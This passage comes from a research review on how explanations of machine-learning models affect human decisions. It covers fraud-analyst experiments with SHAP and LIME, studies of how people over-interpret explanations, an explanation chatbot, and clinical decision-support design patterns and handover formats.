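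A simulation, if used carefully, can still save a team from running a pointless study. In another test, the agent had to detect mislabelled training data from photographs of dogs. It was right more than 95% of the time when given the model's prediction, but only 50–65% of the time when given heat maps. A team with that task could probably do without the heat maps.

The hospital could use a simulation to find out which explanations reveal that a score is likely to be wrong, because its records show which patients came back, but it couldn't train an agent to allocate visits, because the records don't show how the visits should have been allocated.

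### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Explanation methods are easier to test in fraud detection, because a retailer eventually learns which payments were fraudulent. At one large online retailer, a model gives every payment a risk score. The system automatically approves low-risk payments and rejects high-risk ones, and professional analysts review most of those in between. Two experiments tested whether explanations help these analysts.

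Jesus and colleagues ran the first with three analysts and 1,300 past payments. The analysts reviewed 200 payments with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score as well, then 300 with each of three explanation methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter (an attribution method for models built from decision trees). Each explanation listed the six most influential features, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

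Adding the score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy from 62% to 51%. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been about 50% accurate. With explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, but the difference from the score alone was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as a significant gain, contrary to the first paper.

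In the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with the same retailer and three analysts, but used payments the analysts had not seen. They increased the number of payments to 500 for each type of information. They also made the task more realistic: only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's review queue, and analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers counted escalated payments as correct but added ten minutes to the decision time.

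The researchers added two fake explanations as controls. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. If these lists worked as well as SHAP, any benefit of SHAP would come from seeing an explanation, whatever its content.

They also replaced accuracy as the main measure, because a retailer cares about money. Their measure is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

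loss = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments rejected + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

A legitimate purchase counts as four times its value because the researchers estimated that the customer's future business is worth three times the purchase. Rejecting it costs 0.8 times its value, assuming a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business. Approving a fraud costs three times its value. If every payment is $100, an analyst who wrongly rejects five customers costs the retailer $400, while one who approves two frauds costs it $600, despite making fewer mistakes. The weights are rough estimates, partly based on what the analysts said, but they are more realistic than treating every mistake as equal.

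| Information shown | First study: accuracy | First study: seconds | Second study: accuracy | Second study: seconds | Second study: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
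| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

This time the score raised accuracy and saved 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds were saved because analysts escalated 2.2% of payments instead of 5.9%, and each escalation carried a ten-minute penalty. The score did not significantly reduce the revenue lost.

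None of the three explanation methods significantly improved accuracy or reduced losses compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower, by about 15 seconds. The random and irrelevant lists gave similar results to the real explanations.

Accuracy is a poor guide to the retailer's interests. An analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any type of information. A team that chose by accuracy would have picked LIME, which also had the highest loss because analysts who saw it caught 39% of frauds, compared with 49% when they saw the score alone. That difference in frauds caught could be due to chance.

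Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the more realistic design. The share of frauds affects accuracy, but it can't be the whole reason. If the first study's error rates had applied to a queue with 15% fraud, accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone and 72% with the score, so the score would still have lowered accuracy. In the second study, the analysts used the score differently and caught 49% of frauds with it, up from 25%. This may be because the mix of payments was closer to what they see at work, because they could escalate, or because they had more practice. The second study changed all of these at once, so it can't separate their effects.

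Another weakness is that analysts in both studies worked with the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so they could have improved through practice alone. In the second study, SHAP came first among the explanations and the two fake ones came last, by which time analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. The sample is also too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 500 payments per condition, a rough 90% interval for the difference in accuracy between SHAP and the score alone extends about four percentage points either way.

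These experiments are strong evidence against assuming that a popular attribution method will help, but weaker evidence that explanations can't help with fraud, because there were only three analysts and all three methods produced the same kind of list. The analysts also received no feedback on their decisions. They do get feedback at work, and with it they might have learned to use the explanations better.

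Choosing by the analysts' own impressions would have favored LIME, even though it did not measurably improve their decisions. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, and they rated the available information as high quality for 54% of payments with the score alone and 68% with LIME. Their preferences were also not a stable basis for choosing, because in the first study the same analysts had rated LIME significantly lower than the other two methods for speeding up their reviews.

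### Goodwill requests at a car manufacturer

In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) relied largely on stakeholders' impressions to choose explanations for BMW. When a car breaks down after its warranty has expired, the dealer can ask the manufacturer to contribute to the repair bill as goodwill. In an earlier dataset of roughly 689,000 requests, existing rules could handle about half, and human assessors had to examine the rest. A machine-learning model now recommends a contribution from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The assessor and the model decide independently, and the assessor consults the explanation if the two decisions differ.

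The process model has six phases. A team identifies the stakeholders, chooses a type of explanation, designs its presentation, builds it, tests it technically and asks the stakeholders to evaluate it. The team can repeat phases as needed. The process starts from a finished complex model, so it doesn't include a step for checking whether an interpretable model would be good enough.

The stakeholders included assessors, IT specialists and the business specialists who check that decisions follow company strategy. A first survey described the types of explanation in words. Respondents found them all useful and showed little preference, which Haas and colleagues take as a sign that many may not have understood the differences. The team settled on local feature importance, calculated with Kernel SHAP. The choice surprised the researchers, who had expected rules to be popular because the company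 already used them, and business specialists to want a global view.

In the second survey, 23 stakeholders compared four ways of presenting the explanations, including text and charts. They most often chose a text version that also described the decision logic. It received about half of all choices and nearly two thirds of those made by the people who use the recommendations, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The text ranks the features but doesn't show how much each one matters. For the invented patient, it would list living alone above her medicines without showing that living alone has twice the attribution.

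The survey was useful for choosing a format and corrected several of the researchers' guesses, but it is much weaker evidence that the explanations improve goodwill decisions. The median respondent agreed that the explanation increased their trust, that they would follow the recommendation because of it, and that it would help them finish faster. Nobody measured the respondents' trust beforehand, timed them or checked their decisions. The fraud analysts took longer with explanations, so the respondents' expectation that they would finish faster needs to be tested by timing them.

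Agreement to follow the recommendation is even harder to interpret, because the survey didn't ask people to reject bad recommendations. Haas and colleagues warn that greater trust could lead assessors to rely too much on the system. They suggest monitoring whether assessors start to agree or disagree with it too consistently.

Haas and colleagues report that the technical evaluation confirmed the explanations were faithful to the model and stable, meaning that similar requests received similar explanations. Kernel SHAP took up to 25 seconds and about 10 GB of memory, which was acceptable because assessors didn't need the explanations immediately. But the model learned to imitate past assessors, and no one can verify that their decisions were the best ones for the company, so an explanation can be faithful to the model even when the model is repeating a poor decision.

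The company could still test decisions without knowing the ideal contribution for every request. It could take past requests and add some recommendations that clearly break its goodwill policy. Half the assessors would see the explanations and half would see only the recommended percentage. The company could then count how many bad and good recommendations each group rejected.

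## Why do people misread explanations, and what reduces it?

People can form false beliefs from a correct explanation when they use it to answer questions it doesn't cover. Suppose the nurse in the invented hospital sees "lives alone, +0.8" on her patient's chart. The number describes the model correctly, but she may read it as "living alone causes readmission". The model only learned a pattern in past records, where people who lived alone may also have been older or poorer, so the weight doesn't identify a cause that anyone can act on.

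The nurse may also assume that the number applies to all patients. With this formula she would be partly right, because it adds 0.8 to the log-odds of everyone who lives alone. But living alone raises this patient's probability from 27% to 45%, and the reference patient's only from 7% to 14%. If the hospital switched to a model that added the 0.8 only for people over 75, the chart of an 80-year-old who lives alone would look the same. The nurse couldn't tell from the chart which model the hospital was using, and with the new one she would be wrong to expect the same effect in a 50-year-old.

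### Folk concepts of behaviour

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, trace such errors to how people make sense of behaviour in general. People tend to understand a machine by analogy with a person. Participants in a 1944 experiment attributed human-like behaviour to simple moving shapes. In a 2021 study, even computer-science students attributed human-like thinking to an AI system, and the effect was stronger when the explanation was in ordinary language.

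People do this using categories that psychologists call "folk concepts of behaviour". Jacovi and colleagues illustrate four of them with a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris covers the camera, so the software misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. The car speeds up, hits a bump that it couldn't detect, and leaves the road.

| Folk concept | In the crash | For the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
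| Representation cause: something that affects how the system represents the situation | The sign, the camera and the debris | The entry "lives alone" in her record |
| Internal representation: how the system represents the situation | "The limit here is 50" | Whatever "lives alone" stands for in the model |
| External cause: something that affects the outcome but not the representation | The bump | The hospital's decision to flag everyone at 40% or above |
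| Contrast case: what happens when one of the causes is different | The same road with a clean camera | The reference patient, who lives with someone |

If an explanation leaves out one of these pieces, the recipient is likely to fill the gap with a guess. Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if it leaves the recipient with a coherent mental model, one that the system's later behavior doesn't contradict. A wrong guess fails this test once a case arises that contradicts it. They examined several families of explanation methods and found at least one piece missing from each.

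| Method | Pieces supplied | Pieces missing | A guess that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training cases | Contrast case | Representation cause, representation | The model uses the same similarities that a person notices |
| Influence functions | Contrast case, representation cause | Representation | The model learned some property that the two cases share |
| Feature attribution | Representation cause, and for some types of input the contrast case | Representation, and for text the contrast case | The model understands a word the way the reader does |
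| Concept attribution | Representation, and in some versions the contrast case | Representation cause, and often the contrast case | The model found the concept where a person would look for it |
| Rationales written in ordinary language | Representation | Representation cause, contrast case | The same as for concept attribution |

Concept attribution identifies which human concepts, such as "whiskers", a model has detected in an input. Someone who learns that the model detected whiskers in a photograph of a cat will assume it was using the cat's face. But the model may have mistaken long grass in the background for whiskers, in which case it will make mistakes on other photographs with similar grass.

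Feature attribution can identify an important word without showing which of its meanings the model used. Suppose a model rates the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". The reader can't tell whether the model treats the word as a nationality or a type of food, and so can't predict what it would do with "Best Indian" or "Best fish".

The nurse's chart has the same gap. To the nurse, living alone means the patient has nobody to notice when she gets worse or remind her to take her medicines. The formula represents living alone only as a 1 and a weight, so the nurse supplies all of that meaning. If the chart also leaves out the reference patient, the nurse has to guess who the patient is being compared with.

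Jacovi and colleagues recommend supplying all the relevant pieces and letting people test their guesses by questioning the system. This would help with the belief that "+0.8" holds for everyone, because the nurse could enter a 50-year-old and see that the score doesn't change. It wouldn't help with the belief that living alone causes readmission. The score goes up whenever a patient over 75 lives alone, as the nurse expects, so her mental model is coherent but may still be false. Coherence tests only her beliefs about the model, and she would need evidence about patients to correct her belief about what causes readmission. The analysis also argues from examples and includes no user study to show how often people make these guesses.

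### How often people over-interpret

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured this in an online experiment with 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of a model that sorts people into high or low risk of a chronic disease. The model was a logistic regression with seven inputs for 101 participants and a decision tree for the other 99. Both models are interpretable, so the researchers could make every explanation faithful, which meant that participants' false conclusions couldn't have come from an inaccurate explanation.

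Everyone saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and a different person:

- the model itself, as an equation with a table of weights or as a tree
- global feature importance, as a bar chart
- a decision surface, which is a map of how the prediction changes as two inputs vary and the rest stay fixed
- a counterfactual, in words

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One was about information the explanation contained and the other was about information it lacked, so the right answer to the second was always "cannot infer". For the bar chart, one such statement was that increasing someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. Participants couldn't infer this because the bars showed how much each input mattered but not in which direction.

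| Explanation | Right about what it contained | Right that it didn't contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the published regression coefficients. Guessing randomly among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so for three of the four explanations, people did worse than chance at spotting that the answer wasn't there.

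Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easier to over-interpret. The table only partly supports this. People found counterfactuals harder to understand than the two charts and over-interpreted them significantly less. But the model itself was the hardest to understand, and the charts did not lead to significantly more false conclusions than the model did. Each explanation also had its own statements, and some may have been more tempting than others.

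Understanding an explanation did not stop participants from drawing conclusions it didn't support. Those who did well on questions about what the explanations contained did about as badly as everyone else on questions about what was missing. With feature importance and with the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were also significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". A hospital would therefore miss the problem if it only tested whether nurses could read the chart or asked how sure they were.

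### Correcting a misreading in conversation

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tests whether supplying the missing information reduces misreading. The researchers first interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about an applicant, Alex, who had scored 31 on a request for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how one person's score changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. With each one, they had to say which three inputs mattered most, whether a given input had raised or lowered the score, what increasing it would do, and what Alex could change to reach 50. None of the three explanations is enough to answer all four questions.

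Participants generally read the explanations correctly but rarely noticed when an explanation didn't contain the answer they were looking for. All nine ranked the inputs from the ICE curves, usually by taking the steepest curve as the most important. For the invented patient, that would put living alone ahead of her past admissions, which have the larger SHAP value. Seven assumed the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four took a negative SHAP value to mean that Alex should increase that input. All nine also assumed Alex's curves would hold for other applicants, which is the nurse's second mistake.

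Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, a term from software development. An explanation doesn't show how the method produced it, which rarely matters until someone asks a question whose answer depends on those details. The person then makes up a plausible account of how the explanation works and reasons from that.

The participants next saw all three explanations on one dashboard, which together answered every question. Many stayed with their favourite and used the others to confirm what they already believed. One had ranked the inputs using the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP values gave a similar ranking, and concluded that the curves had been a good way to rank them. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably change their minds either. One person read the SHAP values and still thought that the inputs in the counterfactual were the important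 ones, because the chatbot had never explained why a counterfactual can't show which inputs are important. Systems like iSee, which respond to a dissatisfied user by offering another explanation, may have the same problem.

*Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) argues that a single fixed explanation may fail because people differ in what they know and want, and that computer scientists have mostly neglected conversation. But the interviews suggest that conversation helps only if it addresses the mistaken reading first.

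Explanation Navigator is a chatbot built to do this. Its designers wrote an entry for each explanation method, covering its purpose, how it works, and which conclusions it can't support. Suppose the nurse is looking at her patient's attributions and asks, "Does living alone matter most for all our patients?" The chatbot takes four steps:

1. It identifies what she wants to know, which is how the model treats patients in general.
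2. It compares this with the entry for the explanation on her screen, which covers one patient.
3. It tells her that the chart can't answer the question, and why: the shares describe how this patient differs from a reference patient.
4. It shows her an explanation that can answer it, such as global feature importance, and says why that one is suitable.

If the chart contains the answer to the question, the chatbot gives it directly. A language model interprets the question and words the reply, while ordinary code calculates the explanations. This division reduces the risk of invented numbers. The design follows research on teaching, which found that people give up a misconception more readily when a text names it, explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative.

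Xuan and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 316 people, using the credit-card scenario. Half saw SHAP values and half saw ICE curves, and each half had three groups. One group saw only the explanation, with a short note on what it shows. The second used a version of the chatbot that stopped after step 3, and the third used the full version. The two chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Participants could answer four of the questions from the explanation, and for the other six the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

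| Correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot, steps 1–3 | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP values, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These are large gains, and participants had to apply what they had learned to new applicants. A habit of answering "cannot tell" wouldn't explain the gains, because it would have lowered scores on the answerable questions. The paper reports 49.3% overall, but 67.6% on four questions and 28.7% on the other six average to 44.3%. This discrepancy is small compared with the improvement.

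It is less certain which part of the chatbot caused the improvement. The experiment had no group whose chatbot gave other explanations without first correcting the misreading, and only the nine interviews suggest that such a chatbot would do worse. The chatbot groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without a chatbot, and practised with at least ten questions. The test followed immediately, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

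Even with the full chatbot, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Xuan and colleagues note that they tested only two types of local explanation, in one scenario, with mostly non-technical participants. All the questions concerned the model's score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot would stop people from mistaking a weight for a real-world cause. If the nurse asked whether company would keep her patient out of hospital, the chatbot could tell her that the chart doesn't show this. But step 4 couldn't offer her a method that would answer her question, because all the methods it can use describe the model.

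Participants spent about seven minutes talking to the full chatbot, but the nurse has one minute per patient. The hospital could instead use the chatbot to train nurses before they start working with the charts, which is also closer to what the experiment tested.

### What Grice's maxims require of a display

During a busy shift, people have to read the chart correctly without discussing it. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests still judging it by the rules of conversation. He draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who argued that explaining something is taking part in a conversation, and on the philosopher Paul Grice, who described what people expect of a cooperative speaker. Miller argues that Grice's four groups of maxims apply as well to pictures as to speech.

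| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | What it would mean for the nurse's chart |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | The heading is "What raised this score", since the model can't support "Why she will come back" |
| Quantity | Give as much information as necessary, and no more | The chart includes the reference patient but leaves out inputs that barely moved the score |
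| Relation | Be relevant | The chart doesn't appear as the answer to "Would a visit help?" |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | The chart shows 13 percentage points for living alone instead of 0.8 in log-odds |

The maxims also help explain the misreading. Listeners assume that a speaker is following them and draw conclusions from that, which Grice called implicature. If someone says that the food at a party "was certainly healthy", the listener infers that it wasn't very nice. Similarly, if software puts "lives alone" near the top of a chart because its number is large, a nurse may infer that the hospital thinks it bears on her decision.

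Miller describes experiments by Tetlock and colleagues that show how strong this assumption is. People predicted a student's grades after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant details about him made their predictions less extreme in both cases, apparently because they assumed the details were there for a reason. A chart with thirty bars could therefore make an urgent case look less urgent. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people that they had picked the details at random, which suggests that people read information differently when they know how it was selected. A line such as "These inputs moved the score most, whether or not anyone can change them" might help the nurse in the same way, though the experiments concerned descriptions of a person, not charts of a model.

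A short note may not be enough, however. In the chatbot experiment, the people who saw only the explanation had a note describing what it communicates, but they missed more than 70% of the unanswerable questions. A note that names the most likely mistake might work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

Jacovi and colleagues' advice to supply every missing piece also conflicts with the maxim of quantity. Miller reports an experiment with song recommendations in which explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the best understanding of the system, but took more effort than people thought worthwhile. The chatbot avoids this conflict by mentioning a limit only when it is relevant to a question. Designers of a fixed chart have to guess which limit matters most, and they could guess better by showing a few nurses a draft and asking what they conclude from it.

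### When two methods give different reasons

Two methods may give conflicting reasons for the same model output, which researchers call the disagreement problem. For the invented patient, SHAP ranks past admissions first and LIME ranks living alone first, although both are right. In other cases, one method's description of the model is wrong, and a reader can't tell from the two ranked lists whether this has happened.

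*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews in which seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive-care units across Australia said what they would do. They looked at a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the three main factors behind the warning, as calculated by each of two methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but the second method didn't list that sign. For the other patient, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

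The disagreement didn't worry the clinicians much, provided the warning was accurate. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and weigh the explanation alongside everything else they knew. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong. Three pointed out different reasons can lead to the same decision. A few were more concerned, and one senior doctor said information out of context could be enough to make them less certain.

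This is a sensible attitude to an alarm because, whichever factor comes first, the next step is to examine the patient, and the examination can correct a poor explanation. But the warnings in both scenarios were correct, whereas clinicians on a ward don't know in advance which warnings are correct. The participants also only said what they would do with a prototype on a screen, and nobody observed them making decisions. Rahman recommends further research on cases where the system's prediction conflicts with what clinicians expect.

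How they chose between the explanations is more concerning. Twelve said they trust the tool more when it agrees with their own thinking, and one doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". If the model relies on something absurd, such as the time of day when a nurse took a reading, a faithful explanation will look wrong. A clinician who picks an unfaithful one because it looks more plausible would discard the evidence that the model is faulty. Rahman is more hopeful, arguing that disagreement encourages clinicians to scrutinise the output.

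The discharge nurse can tolerate less disagreement between the lists, because her next step may depend on which reason comes first. She might book a check-up with a doctor if past admissions top the list, or the home visit if living alone does. Examining the patient won't tell her which list to follow, since both describe the model correctly. If she saw both, she might pick the one that suits her. The hospital would do better to decide which question she needs answered and show her one list, labelled with what it measures.

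## Which clinical habits of reasoning and communication do decision-support systems borrow?

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a patient. Clinicians already compare patients with one another, present information in a fixed order when handing over a patient, and cite published studies when advising each other. Designers copy these habits so that clinicians have less to learn and are less likely to misread the output. Clinicians often like the resulting designs, but the evidence comes mostly from interviews and small studies of prototypes, and a familiar format may lead people to trust a prediction more than they should.

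Xie, Chen and Gao (2019) hypothesize in *Outlining the Design Space of Explainable Intelligent Systems for Medical Diagnosis* that doctors will find a system more explainable if it speaks their language and "thinks like" a doctor. They interviewed six doctors in California but did not test a system. The doctors weighed information by factors such as urgency, the severity of the consequences and the reliability of a test, but said that doctors have different "styles" of doing this. A system that copied one doctor's reasoning might therefore puzzle another. What clinicians do in front of each other, such as how they set out results or hand over a patient, is probably easier to copy.

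### Design patterns

A design pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring design problem. Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, developed patterns for a system that suggests diagnoses in child health. They began with 20 pieces of information that might help to explain a diagnosis, such as similar cases, evidence against the diagnosis, and how certain it is. Experienced paediatricians rated the importance of these pieces in seven situations. In five of them, the paediatrician explains a diagnosis to a colleague who is impartial, agrees or disagrees, or to a parent who agrees or disagrees. In the other two, the system explains its diagnosis to a paediatrician who agrees or disagrees.

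The researchers included disagreement because it may change what people need to hear. A clinician who rejects the system's diagnosis may especially want to see where the two views differ. The researchers turned the paediatricians' needs into patterns, built a mock-up and tested it in a second study with paediatricians. The table applies three of the patterns to an invented child with suspected asthma.

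| What the clinician needs to know | What the screen might show |
|---|---|
| Which information supports the diagnosis, and which contradicts it | The child coughs at night, but an inhaler didn't help |
| Why it is this diagnosis and not another, and which value would have changed it | With a temperature above 38.5 °C, the system would have suggested a chest infection |
| What would make the diagnosis more certain | The result of a breathing test |

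The last pattern fits clinical work particularly well, because doctors often have to choose the next test. The system can calculate which missing result would change its certainty most, but the doctor still has to judge whether the test is worth the time and discomfort.

In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew 12 patterns from existing systems. They searched ten years of research, found 2,168 papers and kept 43 that proposed an interface for health professionals and gave reasons for its design. They then discussed the patterns with 12 healthcare professionals who had between 1 and 30 years of experience.

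*Patient vs Cohort* copies the habit of judging a patient against similar ones. Clinicians may not know whether a predicted value is high or low, so the screen overlays it on the figures for a relevant group. For the invented hospital's patient, it could mark her 45% on a chart of 1,000 past discharges, showing the nurse that she is in the top fifth. Five of the professionals said the pattern made their own clinical experience visible and gave them more confidence in their judgement. Four warned that a badly chosen group could introduce bias. The same 45% might look ordinary on a chart of patients who had all been in hospital twice last year.

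*Delayed Prediction* hides the system's prediction until the clinician has entered a preliminary decision, which resembles asking for a second opinion only after forming a first one. In one system for eye disease, ophthalmologists submit their own assessment before they can see the AI's. Nine of the 12 professionals thought that delaying the prediction might help novices most. A doctor with one year's experience said that seeing the AI's decision first might lead her to premature assumptions. Three professionals objected that warnings of urgent conditions such as sepsis should appear immediately.

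*Hiding Explanations by Default* describes an interface that shows the prediction and leaves the explanation one click away. Clinicians usually open the explanation when they disagree with the system, much as they would question a colleague whose conclusion surprised them. This saves time, but it won't catch errors that the clinician and the model share. If both miss a fracture, for example, the clinician has no reason to open an explanation that might have revealed the mistake.

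People in different jobs may also want different amounts of detail. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung et al., 2026) describes a two-level display for a system that recommends ventilator settings in intensive care. The first level shows how certain the recommendation is and warns of unusual input values. The second shows which inputs were available, how much each mattered, and simplified rules. Four doctors and four nurses liked the first level. The doctors also found the second useful, but the nurses found it too detailed. Eight people are too few to establish a general difference between doctors and nurses, but the two-level design doesn't depend on such a difference.

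The collection by Sheng and colleagues is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence. They treated the 43 papers as best practice, so they listed patterns that designers had used and given a reason for. They noticed that some reasons reflected the designers' views more than the users', so they interviewed the professionals. Those interviews added practical warnings, such as the one about sepsis, but they recorded opinions about examples rather than decisions about patients.

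The researchers also ran workshops in which 14 designers used the patterns to sketch interfaces for their own projects. Seven designers used them to look for more options, seven to simplify a crowded screen, and five to find needs that clinicians had not mentioned. One designer had previously worked with clinicians who wanted to know what supported or contradicted an AI's decision. He showed them feature attributions, but they said they preferred evidence from the medical literature. A list of options could have revealed this preference before he designed anything. Because the workshops ended with sketches, they don't show whether clinicians would make better decisions with the finished screens.

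### Handing over a patient

When a shift ends, clinicians have to tell the next team what matters about each patient, and many use a set format. One of the best known is SBAR, short for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. UF Health's training page *What is SBAR?* explains that with a shared format, both sides know what to expect and can more easily notice when something is missing. A system that presented its output in this order would be following a behavioural template, a set sequence of actions or exchanges copied from established human practice.

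Filling in the format for the invented patient shows which parts a risk model can supply.

| Part | What a ward nurse might say | What the system could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Situation: what is going on? | "She's going home today, and we need to decide about the visit." | She is due for discharge today |
| Background: what is the context? | "She's been in twice this year, takes eight medicines and lives alone." | The same facts, from her record |
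| Assessment: what do I think the problem is? | "She gets her tablets muddled, and nobody at home will notice." | A 45% risk of readmission, above the hospital's 40% threshold |
| Recommendation: what do I suggest or need from you? | "Could you see her on Thursday?" | Nothing |

The last part of the format stays empty because the model can't predict whether a visit would help. The format makes this gap easy to see, but it may also tempt developers to fill it with "Visit recommended" whenever a score passes 40%. The nurse would then see the result of an automatic rule where she expects a colleague's judgement.

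Evidence that a set format can make handovers safer comes from communication between people. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied I-PASS at nine hospitals. This format covers illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. After the hospitals introduced it, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. These improvements can't all be attributed to the format, because the programme also included training and observation of handovers, and the study compared the same hospitals before and after.

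Developers of explanations might learn most from the last step of I-PASS, in which the receiver repeats the main points back. If the nurse had to restate what the chart showed, she might say "living alone gives her an 80% risk", and the system could correct her. The hospital would still have to test this, because a step that works between two doctors may become a formality between a clinician and a computer.

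In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians how such a system should communicate. Three doctors and four nurses from an intensive-care unit in Bristol took part in two group interviews of about 35 minutes each. They discussed how they decide when a patient can leave the unit, how they pass on information, and what they would want from an AI system.

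They thought clinicians would be more willing to use a recommendation phrased as "options available to you" than one phrased as "you should do this". One doctor would trust a system more if it said that certain factors supported discharge than if it only said the patient could go. Another was "really uncomfortable" with a system recommending an action and would rather see the data and make their own decision.

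However, the same doctor worried that someone shown three options might not think of a fourth. A list of factors supporting discharge carries a similar risk if it omits those against it. The paediatric pattern, which shows both, would be better to copy.

The clinicians also described habits that a system could follow. One doctor, who goes through a patient's charts by organ system and adds up the problems, suggested a flag such as "this patient is being held up by brain and cardiovascular". A nurse mentioned SBAR as a tool for handovers. Clark and colleagues recommend presenting explanations in formats like these. An attribution chart could group its inputs by organ system without changing the model, so this would take little work to try.

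Much of a handover isn't in the computer. The clinicians said they need to stand at the end of the bed and look at the patient. A patient with delirium, for example, may need constant intervention, which can be hard to see in the recorded data. A system can use the format of a colleague's handover, but the format doesn't show that the colleague has usually seen the patient and the system hasn't.

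These workshops are a good source of design ideas, but they can't show that the preferred wording leads to better discharge decisions. The researchers held only one round of short online interviews, and no consultants, the most senior hospital doctors, took part.

### Support from published studies

Clinicians also need to check a colleague's advice. In *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), Qian Yang and colleagues found that they often do this by referring to scientific literature. The researchers then built a tool to help clinicians check an AI's suggestions in a similar way. It uses GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to find and summarise relevant research.

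The decision-support screen shows the patient's details, medical history and test results, then the AI's suggested diagnosis and treatment. Relevant studies appear below these with a short summary of each, according to *When Do Doctors Trust the AI's Recommendation* (2023). Healio's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with Yang, reports prototypes for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care. Doctors found the studies easy to follow and preferred them to an account of the AI's inner workings. Yang says in Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors' trust by giving advice like a colleague* that teaching doctors how the AI makes its predictions wasn't enough.

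The studies that the tool finds don't explain the model in this field's sense, because they don't describe what it computes. Suppose a model suggests a drug because patients at one hospital usually got it. The tool could still find a sound trial of that drug. The doctor would then have a good reason to prescribe it, but no reason to trust the model's next suggestion. To find out whether the model is faulty, the hospital also needs a faithful explanation of the model.

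Published studies contain evidence about what happens when clinicians act, which explanations of a risk model lack. A trial of home visits would be more relevant to the discharge nurse's decision than any division of the 45% among three inputs. She would learn from it how the visits affected the average patient in the trial, and she would still have to judge whether her own patient is similar.

To make that judgement, she could use PICO, a framework that breaks a clinical question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome. In her case, these would be recently discharged patients who live alone, a home visit, no visit, and readmission within a month. *Clinical Evidence Engine* (2021) mentions PICO training as one way to teach clinicians to turn their questions into good search terms. It argues that literature-based systems can complement those that predict from patient data.

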